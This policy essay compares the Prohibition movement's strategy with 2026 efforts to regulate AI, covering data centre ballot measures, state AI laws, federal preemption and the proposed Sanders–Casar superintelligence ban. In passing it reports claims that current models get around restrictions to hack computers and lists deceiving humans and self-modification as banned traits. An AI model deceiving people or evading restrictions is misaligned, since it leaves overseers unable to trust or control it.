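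AI safety advocates face no opposing bloc comparable to the German-Americans, who cancelled out many dry votes. Few Americans think AI is developing too slowly, and those who do are unlikely to change parties over it. Voters also seem willing to see the industry restrained. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This gives politicians room to regulate AI, but it doesn't make them fear losing votes if they don't.

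### The Democratic wave

Any account of how AI affected the 2026 midterms has to begin with the Democrats winning their largest majority in Congress for half a century. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 voters for the progressive polling project Navigator. Asked to choose five issues that had affected their vote, 60% included inflation and the cost of living. The AP Voter Poll found most voters exhausted with President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The Republicans who lost their seats included some who had never mentioned AI and some whom the two AI networks had supported for opposite reasons.

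It is hard to tell how much opposition to AI data centres affected the 2026 midterms. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits it with helping to shape important races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. But those Democrats were also running against an unpopular president, and the national swing also helped Democrats elsewhere.

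Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports a more striking result: 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had "booster" ratings on its scorecard. That is hard to interpret without knowing how many Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If most Republicans were, a wave against the party would produce roughly the same result by chance. The magazine also found that the parties' average positions differed clearly on data centres but were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. So a voter who cared only about AI safety often had little reason to prefer one party's candidate.

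The evidence from advertising points the other way. Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements did worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. This is plausible, since Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had become more sceptical of them as the election approached. Democrats in the hardest races may also have been the most willing to try a new message. If either explanation is right, the raw comparison is weak evidence about whether the message worked.

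A fairer test would resemble Ohio in 1905, when voters rejected one Republican and elected the rest of the ticket. Researchers could look for places where Republicans on the same ballot took different positions on AI, and see whether the more sceptical ones won more votes than the others. Primaries would be better, because party loyalty isn't a factor and a few thousand voters can decide the result. The first major AI primary, in Manhattan, couldn't test this because both leading candidates were on the same side.

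## From local bans to a constitutional amendment

For most of its first twenty years, the Anti-Saloon League pressed legislators for local option, a much smaller thing than national prohibition.

### One county at a time

Once a state had passed a local option law, drys in a county could collect signatures for a vote on going dry. If they won, the saloons had to close. Massachusetts and Arkansas made localities vote again every year. *Group Threat and Policy Change* (Andrews and Seguin, 2015) describes how the League planned to turn these local bans into a national one. When most of a state's counties were dry, the state would follow, and when enough states were dry, the country would too. The League's Michigan branch wrote in a leaflet that nineteen more dry states would bring national prohibition. Michigan voters adopted a statewide ban in November 1916.

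Andrews and Seguin found that 1,717 counties, more than half of those in the country, banned alcohol at least once between 1890 and 1919. These bans were easy to undo. The drys later lost 610 of these counties, but won back 352 of them. Still, Andrews and Seguin note that a dry law tended to strengthen itself, because closing the saloons took away the places where wets organised.

In Michigan in 1910, no county with an above-average share of German, Irish and Italian immigrants had gone dry. Counties with few immigrants or city-dwellers were more likely to ban alcohol when the counties around them had many. Andrews and Seguin conclude that people there felt threatened by their neighbours. Some of them may simply have been tired of drunkards from other places. In 1905 a newspaper in South Bend, Indiana, complained that strict enforcement in nearby Elkhart was sending its drinkers to South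 Bend.

### Why small demands recruited more people

Szymanski's *Pathways to Prohibition* (2003) compares this campaign with an earlier one that achieved much less. In the 1880s, drys went straight for statewide bans, mostly through amendments to state constitutions. These failed in Ohio, Michigan, Texas, Pennsylvania and several other states, and Rhode Island adopted one in 1886 but repealed it three years later. The Prohibition Party asked even more of its supporters, who had to leave the party they had always voted for and accept a platform that included women's suffrage.

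Szymanski calls the League's approach "local gradualism" and argues that moderation is sometimes the most effective route to a radical goal. A Republican farmer who made his own cider would never have joined the Prohibition Party, but he might have signed a petition to close the saloon opposite the school. Churches that disagreed about the Prohibition Party and the WCTU could unite behind a local vote. The vote was also winnable, so volunteers learned to run a campaign and had a reason to come back for the next one. The League borrowed the method from the South, where communities had been trying local bans for years.

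The two campaigns differed in more than strategy, since the later one also had professional staff, the Progressive movement and eventually a world war. A 2004 review of *Pathways to Prohibition* concludes from Szymanski's evidence that a movement needs both adaptable local work and the right national conditions. Schrad (2007) is persuaded that movement strategy and openings in a country's institutions worked together. None of this shows that gradualism makes a policy last. The League's local work was gradual, but its national victory was not, and it was the national law that collapsed.

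### Liquor by rail

A dry state could close its saloons, but it could do little to stop liquor arriving by train from other states. In 1890 the Supreme Court ruled that an Illinois brewer could ship beer into dry Iowa and sell it there in its original package, because only Congress could regulate trade between states. Congress responded that year with the Wilson Act, which made liquor subject to state law once it arrived in the state. Eight years later the Court decided that liquor had not "arrived" until it reached the customer, and a large mail-order trade developed under that ruling.

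Woodward-Burns (2025) argues in *Rail Liquor* that this traffic helped push the drys from state campaigns towards national ones. Southern and Western states had encouraged railways to connect them with Midwestern cities, which had many breweries and distilleries.

The drys next tried the Webb-Kenyon Act of March 1913, which forbade shipping liquor into a state for a use that broke the state's law. It carried no penalties, and it had no effect in states that let people import liquor for their own use. President Taft vetoed it as unconstitutional, and Congress overrode him with more than two-thirds of each house. Congress needs the same two-thirds to propose an amendment, so the League had reason to think it could win one, and it announced its campaign that November.

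In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld the Webb-Kenyon Act, and Congress went further by making it a crime to ship liquor for drinking into any state that banned its sale. The drys could have stopped there and let each state choose for itself, with the federal government helping to keep liquor out of dry states, much as happened after repeal. But the League also wanted prohibition in Chicago and New York, which that system would have left wet.

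### What changed between 1913 and 1919

Before the First World War, taxes on alcohol supplied around 30% of federal revenue, so a national ban would have cost the government much of its income. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in February 1913, allowed a federal income tax. The economist Donald Boudreaux and the legal scholar Adam Pritchard have argued that this made Prohibition affordable. That is probably right, but the timing complicates the argument. In 1916 the income tax still raised only about half as much as the liquor taxes, and by the time higher wartime rates had pushed it past them, many members of Congress had already committed themselves to Prohibition.

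State legislatures also gave rural areas more seats than their population justified. New York's constitution guaranteed nearly every county a seat in the lower house, regardless of population, and limited how many state senators the big-city counties could elect. The drys knew their chances would worsen with time. Wayne Wheeler warned that the 1920 census would bring dozens of new wet congressmen from the growing cities.

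In the November 1916 elections, four states, including Michigan, voted for statewide bans, and League supporters won so many seats in Congress that a two-thirds majority for a constitutional amendment became possible. When the House voted on the amendment the following year, 69% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans supported it.

Then the war removed most of the remaining resistance. Even New York City accepted a one o'clock closing time, reasoning that this was late enough for people waiting to be called up. When the drys' demands threatened to delay a wartime food supply bill, President Wilson asked them to leave out beer and wine. They agreed, so the grain ban at first covered only spirits.

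The Senate approved the amendment by 65 votes to 20 on 1 August 1917. The day after the House vote in December, the Senate accepted the House's changes by 47 to 8. States would have seven years to ratify, and the liquor trade would have a year to wind up its business. Some wets had supported a time limit because they expected the drys to miss it.

The drys won ratification in less than thirteen months. Fifteen states ratified in 1918 and 21 more in the first sixteen days of 1919, because most legislatures met only in odd-numbered years. About four in five state legislators who voted were in favour. In the end 46 of the 48 states ratified, all but Connecticut and Rhode Island.

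Congress had also passed a temporary ban on beer and wine to save grain for the war, though Wilson didn't sign it until ten days after the fighting stopped. Humanities points out that because of such measures, many Americans were already living under partial prohibition when the thirty-sixth state ratified the amendment.

### Why the drys wanted an amendment

The League had two reasons for choosing an amendment over an ordinary law. The first was that a national ban by statute would probably have failed in court, because judges at the time did not think Congress could forbid people to make or sell goods within a single state in peacetime.

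The second was to make the ban hard to repeal. Earlier bans were "statutory, not constitutional", as the economic historian Jason Taylor notes in the Mackinac Center's *The Great Depression pushed relegalization into the Overton Window*. The legislatures of the 1850s had repealed theirs by simple majority. Repealing an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. With 48 states, any 13 could block repeal, and in 1920 the 13 least populous had about 5% of the country's population. Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the amendment, said in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

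He was proved wrong within three years. Because the arithmetic made repeal look impossible, the drys had little reason to compromise on beer, although Congress could have allowed weak beer by an ordinary vote.

### Did the drys outrun the public?

Woodward-Burns concludes that the national ban went against voters' preferences. There were no opinion polls, but some states had voted on the question. Californians rejected statewide prohibition in 1914, 1916 and 1918, but their legislature ratified the amendment in January 1919. Ohio's legislature ratified it the same month, but voters overturned its decision that November by 479 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that this vote did not count, because the Constitution left ratification to legislatures.

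Andrews and Seguin count 28 states with statewide bans by 1919, so at least eight of the first 36 to ratify had never adopted one. Even dry states were often less dry than the League's maps suggested. Virginia's ban, for example, let a household order a quart of spirits a month from outside the state. People who voted for such a law had agreed to close the saloons but not to give up drink.

There is also evidence that the amendment had popular support. The legislators who ratified in January 1919 had mostly won their seats two months earlier, when voters knew the amendment was coming. Michigan's voters rejected the return of beer and wine by more than three to two in April 1919. The drys probably had a majority in most states but not in most big cities, and many people in that majority wanted something milder than they got. Statewide votes would have shown the League how strong its support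 was, but it avoided them where it could and so went into the 1920s overestimating how many people would obey.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

Opponents of AI data centres have moved through the first stages much faster than the drys did. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

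Piqua, one of the five, is an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a billion-dollar data centre. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Piqua's residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had earlier approved a ban that only another public vote can lift. These are small versions of the drys' constitutional strategy, except that the public voted on them.

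The fight over data centres has already reached the states. New York had a ban by July, and *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) reports that the president attributed it to Governor Kathy Hochul's political motives. In September, Texas ordered its environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the state has passed new rules. In Ohio, 71% of respondents to an October poll favoured a temporary statewide ban.

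These campaigns are less like the League's than they look on the map. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, noise and land, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, found that communities had mostly paused projects to rethink their policies and negotiate benefits, whereas few dry counties were trying to negotiate better terms with brewers.

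A dry county also showed voters on a small scale what a dry nation would be like, so those who liked the first had some reason to like the second. Keeping a data centre out of a town gives residents no such preview of a world without superintelligence, and they can get everything they wanted while AI companies carry on elsewhere. Electricity may be an exception, since a data centre in the next county can raise bills for towns on the same grid. Higher bills could push data centre opponents towards wider laws, as liquor arriving by rail pushed the drys.

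### State AI laws and the fight over preemption

State AI safety laws look more like a step toward national regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt in 2024 and signed a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws apply to a handful of companies that operate nationwide, so a rule in one large state can change what they do everywhere, whereas no dry state had that much influence over a brewer in Milwaukee.

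Through the Webb-Kenyon Act, Congress helped states enforce alcohol laws stricter than the national ones. The AI industry now wants Congress to block stricter state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

Since then the proposals have offered safety advocates more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft of a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory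 Standard*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports. One of its aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

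The largest offer came in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe and let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model, which no state can do. It would also override state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the state laws still stood.

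Advocates would face a hard choice about whether to accept such a deal. A federal power to block releases would be worth more than every state law so far, provided officials used it. If they didn't, the states could no longer step in. The drys never faced this choice, because the Eighteenth Amendment gave enforcement power to both Congress and the states. Advocates could ask for the same arrangement, with federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The companies would probably resist, since they want a federal law mainly to avoid fifty sets of rules.

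### Years instead of decades

The League took 26 years from its founding to win ratification, and many AI safety advocates expect superintelligence in far less time. Even the last stage, from the announcement of the amendment campaign to ratification by the thirty-sixth state, took over five years. A three-year ban on state laws would have meant little to the drys, but it covers most of the time left for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

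On this view, advocates do not have time for patient local work and should go straight to Congress and to other governments. They also have less need to build from local laws to national ones, because Congress can now regulate almost any national industry by statute. A federal AI law does not need ratification by the states, as a constitutional amendment does (36 states for the Prohibition amendment, 38 today). The stages may go faster too, since California passed its safety law a year after the first one failed, and most of the 300 or more local data centre restrictions since 2023 date from 2026.

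The drys' record also gives reasons to start locally even when time is short. Congress moved quickly in 1917 because, when the war came, the League already had a draft, a voting list and allies in half the states. The League could not have planned the war, but it could prepare for an emergency like it. State AI laws prepare advocates in a similar way, for example by giving officials experience with incident reports and showing lawyers where the definitions fail. If a disaster then persuades Congress to act within weeks, Congress will copy whatever text is available.

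The drys rushed to beat the 1920 census and ended up with a law that went further than much of the public wanted. AI safety advocates who believe they have five years may be tempted to do the same. A ban that lasted fourteen years, as Prohibition did, would be a failure by temperance standards, but it could get the world through the period these advocates fear most. That would work only if people used those years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Otherwise the world would face the same danger when the ban ended, and companies would have much better chips.

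### Moving the building

A local ban partly served the League's purposes even when some people got around it, because a man was less likely to drink his wages on the way home if the nearest saloon was twenty miles away. A local data centre ban also helps nearby residents, but it reduces the danger from advanced AI only if it leaves developers with less computing power overall.

So far it has barely done that. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, and developers can build some of it elsewhere. Another Tom's Hardware report, *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*, gives a higher total, but most of the bans may be in places where no developer ever wanted to build.

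State action could matter more. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculate that builders have started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 across the 20 biggest states. They expect another 62 gigawatts in 2028, but builders have not started on most of it, and they consider a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to it. One Texas site, planned at 6.4 gigawatts, is meant mostly for Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Yet three weeks after the election, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026), the bank still thought 52 gigawatts could come online in 2028. Investors, at least, don't seem to expect the restrictions to stop the industry.

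If they did, some of the computing would move abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes American companies looking into this, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hoping to take the business. This could be worse for safety than doing nothing, because American inspectors would find it harder to see what the chips were training. But even a year's delay is valuable to someone who thinks safety research needs more time. A company short of power has to choose between training new models and serving its customers, and it might well cut service to customers first.

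A company can't avoid a law aimed at developers by training its models elsewhere. If it trains them in Abu Dhabi and does business in California, it still has to publish a safety plan in California. But a safety plan is only a document, and no state has yet forbidden a company to train a model.

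## The Volstead Act: definition, penalties and enforcement

The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. This helped it pass, because legislators who wanted to close the saloons could vote for it while assuming that the phrase meant whiskey. Congress defined the phrase months after the states had ratified the amendment, in the National Prohibition Act. The law is known as the Volstead Act after Andrew Volstead, the Minnesota Republican who managed it in the House.

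### Half of one per cent

The act set the limit at 0.5% alcohol by volume. Ordinary beer was several times stronger, so the law banned it along with the lightest table wine. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, who drafted much of the bill, chose a figure that federal tax officials already used to decide which drinks counted as liquor and that many dry states had adopted. In states whose laws said only "intoxicating", lawyers could argue at every trial about whether a particular beer made people drunk. A low limit ended those arguments because a chemist could check whether a drink exceeded it.

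During the war, brewers had sold a weaker beer with 2.75% alcohol, and they hoped to keep selling it. Jacob Ruppert, a New York brewer, sued. In January 1920 the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, upholding the 0.5% limit under the wartime ban, and in June it upheld the same limit under the amendment. Until then, people who liked beer but disliked saloons could still think they had voted for a law that suited them.

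The act targeted the liquor trade. It did not punish buying or drinking, and people could keep and serve at home whatever they had bought before it took effect, so anyone with enough money could stock up. Daniel Okrent writes in *Last Call* that the Yale Club in New York stored enough for fourteen years, about as long as Prohibition lasted. A first conviction for making or selling liquor carried at most six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, and a judge could padlock a building for a year.

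### Sacramental wine, prescriptions and grape juice

Priests needed wine for Mass, and Jewish families drank it at home on the Sabbath and at Passover, so the government let clergy obtain it by permit. Withdrawals for religious use rose from about 2.1 million gallons in the 1922 fiscal year to 2.9 million in 1924. The Federal Council of Churches, a Protestant body that supported Prohibition, pointed out that religious demand could not have grown that much in two years. Some of the surplus went to men who posed as rabbis and submitted lists of invented congregants. Louis Ginzberg, a leading scholar of Jewish law, tried to end the embarrassment this caused by ruling in 1922 that unfermented grape juice could be used instead.

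Doctors could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days. The American Medical Association had resolved in 1917 that alcohol had no proven value as a medicine, but five years later about half of the doctors who answered its survey called whiskey a necessary medicine. Money may have influenced some of them, since doctors commonly charged around three dollars for a prescription, but others were probably annoyed that Congress was telling them how to practise. The larger fraud was among suppliers. George Remus, a Cincinnati lawyer, bought distilleries for the whiskey in their warehouses, set up drug companies with permits to sell it as medicine, and then had his own men hijack the deliveries.

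Farmers wanted to go on making cider, so Section 29 exempted "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juices that households made for their own use. In 1920 the Bureau of Internal Revenue decided that the 0.5% alcohol limit did not apply to these drinks, which only had to be non-intoxicating in fact. A family could make 200 gallons a year, and officials were unlikely to test it. Growers in California planted more vines and shipped grapes east by rail. One company sold a grape concentrate called Vine-Glo, and its salesmen came to the house to start the fermentation and returned later to bottle the wine. The company's lawyer was Mabel Walker Willebrandt, who had overseen Prohibition cases at the Justice Department until 1929.

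Home brewers had no such exemption. A household could legally make wine of 12%, but anyone who sold a worker a glass of 3% beer was committing a crime. No one had planned this disparity, which arose because lawmakers gave way to farmers and not to brewers. It made the law look arbitrary to the people whose drink it had singled out.

### Enforcement on the cheap

The amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. The drys expected the states to do most of the enforcement, as dry states had before the war, and Wheeler thought about $5 million a year would cover the federal share. In 1920 the Treasury had roughly 1,500 agents for the whole country, and it never had many more than 3,000.

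The League also gave up control over who those agents were. The Volstead Act exempted them from the civil service examination, so congressmen could give the jobs to their supporters, which made it easier to pass the act and fund it. Agents earned less than many skilled workers and dealt daily with people who could pay them several times their salary to ignore violations. Over the decade the government dismissed about one in twelve for offences such as bribery. Congress required an examination in 1927, and more than half of the serving agents failed it.

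Many states had little interest in helping to enforce Prohibition. Maryland never passed an enforcement law. New York passed one in 1921, and according to Okrent its first 4,000 arrests led to six convictions and no jail sentences. The legislature repealed the law two years later. By 1927 the states together were spending under $700,000 a year on enforcing Prohibition, about an eighth of what they spent on enforcing fish and game laws.

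The liquor cases that did reach the federal courts overwhelmed them. By the early 1930s liquor offences made up around two-thirds of federal criminal prosecutions. Judges and prosecutors coped by holding "bargain days", when hundreds of defendants pleaded guilty in return for small fines, which bootleggers could treat as a business expense.

### Who went to jail

An agent with little time and no political protection will arrest people who are easy to convict. This helps explain McGirr's finding that the law weighed most heavily on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor. Police in Virginia raided Black neighbourhoods and poor white households for small quantities of alcohol, while suppliers to wealthier customers usually avoided trouble. Someone who sold alcohol from a kitchen was easier to catch than someone who delivered it to a club, and could rarely afford a good lawyer.

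Money did not always keep people out of prison, and some important people, including Remus, did serve time. But the overall pattern of unequal enforcement damaged the law. It gave poor neighbourhoods a reason to hate Prohibition, and it spared richer drinkers who might have demanded reform sooner if agents had been searching their homes.

### Poisoned alcohol and the Jones Act

Factories used large amounts of alcohol in products such as paint and antifreeze. Since 1906 the government had let them buy it untaxed if its producer added something that made it undrinkable, often wood alcohol, which can blind or kill. Bootleggers stole this alcohol and hired chemists to remove the additives, but the chemists didn't always succeed. At the end of 1926 the Treasury responded by ordering producers to use stronger poison.

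That Christmas, hospitals in New York filled with people who had drunk bad liquor, and many died. Charles Norris, the city's chief medical examiner, accused the government of poisoning alcohol it knew people would drink. Wheeler replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide. The writer Deborah Blum estimated that the programme had killed about 10,000 people by 1933. Her figure is widely repeated but rough, because doctors could seldom tell whether the poison had come from the government's formula or from a careless still. Officials did not set out to kill drinkers, but they kept the policy after they knew it was killing them.

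Congress also tried longer sentences. The Jones Act of March 1929 raised the maximum for a first offence to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, though it advised judges to go easier on casual offenders. Michigan already had a harsh law for repeat offenders, under which a judge in Lansing had sentenced Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to life in prison for selling two pints of liquor. Newspapers across the country told her story, and cases like hers probably helped the wets more than most of their own publicity did.

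### How cities learned what enforcement cost

In *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (*Econometrica*, 2016), Camilo García-Jimeno tried to explain why enforcement weakened in some cities sooner than in others. In his model, a city's residents disagree about whether drinking is wrong and are unsure how much crime a ban will cause. Their votes decide how strictly the police enforce it. Each year they see how much violence there has been, revise their beliefs about how much crime enforcement causes, and choose again how strict it should be.

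He fitted the model to records of police activity, crime and votes on alcohol laws in American cities. He attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to enforcement. As residents learned this, they chose less enforcement, though the written law stayed the same, and the alcohol market recovered to about 60% of its size before Prohibition.

Nobody recorded what the residents of each city believed, so García-Jimeno had to infer their beliefs from how they voted and how their police behaved. A city might also have relaxed enforcement because bootleggers had bribed the police chief, with no learning involved. Still, the model explains why cities with similar laws changed at different speeds and why public opinion changed with them, which a simple story of corruption does not. It also suggests that the drys misjudged what they had won. They had made the amendment almost impossible to repeal, but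 voters in each city could still decide every year how strictly to enforce it.

### The fight over beer

Since repeal looked impossible, opponents of Prohibition in the early 1920s concentrated on the definition of "intoxicating", which Congress could change by an ordinary vote. In 1923 the lawyer Austen Fox and six other rich New Yorkers founded the Moderation League to bring back light beer and wine. The league worked with the American Federation of Labor, whose members wanted beer. In 1926 it surveyed 602 police departments and used the results to argue in Congress that offences had risen sharply under the ban. A Senate subcommittee heard the case for beer and wine that April and rejected it. In November, New Yorkers voted by about three to one to ask Congress to let each state set its own definition of "intoxicating".

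The drys refused every proposal, and they had serious reasons. They thought beer strong enough for people to want would be strong enough to get drunk on, so legalising it would break the amendment. Somebody would have to sell it, which would bring back something like the saloon. Agents would also have to test every glass instead of treating all beer as illegal.

Historians and later campaigners have often suggested that a concession on beer would have saved Prohibition. The best evidence for this is a series of polls by the popular magazine *Literary Digest*.

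| Year | Enforce the law as it stood | Allow beer and light wine | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| 1930 | 30% | 29% | 40% |

The magazine mailed ballots mostly to people with telephones or cars, who were richer than average, and people with strong views were the most likely to reply. The change between the two polls is more reliable than either result. In 1922, people who supported the existing law or a milder one outnumbered those who wanted repeal by almost four to one. By 1930, people who wanted change had started to give up on a milder law.

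Other places tried something close to what the Moderation League wanted, with mixed results. Norway banned spirits and fortified wine but never beer or light wine, and its voters ended the ban in a 1926 referendum after about ten years. Quebec exempted beer and light wine in 1919 and replaced its ban on spirits with government shops two years later. Iceland's drys conceded Spanish wine in 1922 and lost the ban on spirits in 1935, but kept strong beer illegal until 1989.

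A concession on beer would probably have delayed repeal in the United States, but there is little reason to think it would have preserved a ban on spirits permanently. Norway's smugglers and doctors behaved much as America's did, even though Norwegians could buy legal beer. A concession might have changed how Prohibition ended. If drys had bargained over beer in 1924, they would have had some say in the rules that replaced the rest of Prohibition. By 1933 they had almost none.

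### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. Unlike the drys, they put the ban and its definitions in one bill, so critics could attack the definitions before anyone voted for the ban.

The wording of the proposed superintelligence ban has already changed once. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself as covering systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The difference matters because a machine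 that equals people at many tasks is much closer to being built than one that beats them at most.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, as well as its approval before releasing a model to the public. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

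The drys' small enforcement budgets weakened their ban. Under this proposal, an unfunded department would leave the pause in force, so the AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a generous budget and quick hiring. That is a clever feature, whether or not the sponsors intended it. But the companies might also want a say in who got the jobs, as congressmen did in 1919.

The provision most like the Volstead Act's limit of half of one per cent alcohol concerns "precursor" traits. According to Reason, the bill lists six of these, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its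 own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits.

Reason objects that systems already in use meet this test. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The day before Casar posted "Ban RSI", the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason's point is that the systems meet the test anyway because they can "automate" it. Reason also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. That seems less troubling, since criminal law often punishes recklessness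 with things that can kill.

The objection is right that the definition covers current systems, but whether that is a flaw depends on the ban's purpose. The sponsors may want it to cover today's models, which they think are already dangerous because the companies themselves admit they may lose control. Sanders, whom Stan quotes, compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not merely ease off the accelerator. There is also a technical case for drawing the line early, because an AI system, unlike strong beer, could become able to overpower a government, and by then a ban would come too late.

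But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. A voter who likes the idea of banning superintelligence may expect to keep the coding assistant on their laptop, as many voters in 1918 expected to keep their beer. If the bill would take the assistant away, advocates are better off saying so now than letting people find out when prosecutions begin.

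People who agree with the sponsors about the danger have raised similar worries. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them but called for a more measured approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded to the early summary in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a new agency and is open to a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He would rather let a company build a more capable system once it can show an independent authority that the system is under control, which is closer to licensing.

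### Casar's narrower bill

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had already proposed a temporary ban on "recursive AI" as part of a wider package, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

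A narrower ban leaves alone most of what people use and like, the same advantage the Moderation League saw in allowing light wine and beer. It also targets the process many researchers fear most, a loop of machines improving machines, because that loop could outrun any attempt to correct it. But even a short bill must define what it bans. Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, and that Casar pointed to that bill when asked how a narrower ban would work.

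An engineer at an AI company who asks a model to fix a bug in the training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a team of a thousand agents that designs and runs its own experiments overnight. Most people would want to allow the first and many would want to stop the second, but no single measurement separates them. Lawmakers could require a human to approve each new training run, or cap the computing power that AI systems may use for their own experiments. An inspector could check compliance with either rule from records, much as a chemist could measure the alcohol in beer, though a company could satisfy the approval rule with an employee who approves everything.

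### Could anyone enforce a limit on AI?

Prohibition agents faced millions of possible producers, whereas only a few companies train the leading AI models. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips they need, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A government could locate the largest training runs from sales records and power connections, so it would hardly face the problem of finding producers that defeated the Treasury's 1,500 agents.

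It gets harder lower down. Take the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. Over 90 days, one chip would manage

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

so about 3,200 chips would reach the threshold in three months. At two dollars per chip per hour, renting them would cost around $14 million. They would draw perhaps 4.5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a leading developer's site uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about twice the threshold. The European Union uses the same number to decide which models carry extra duties.

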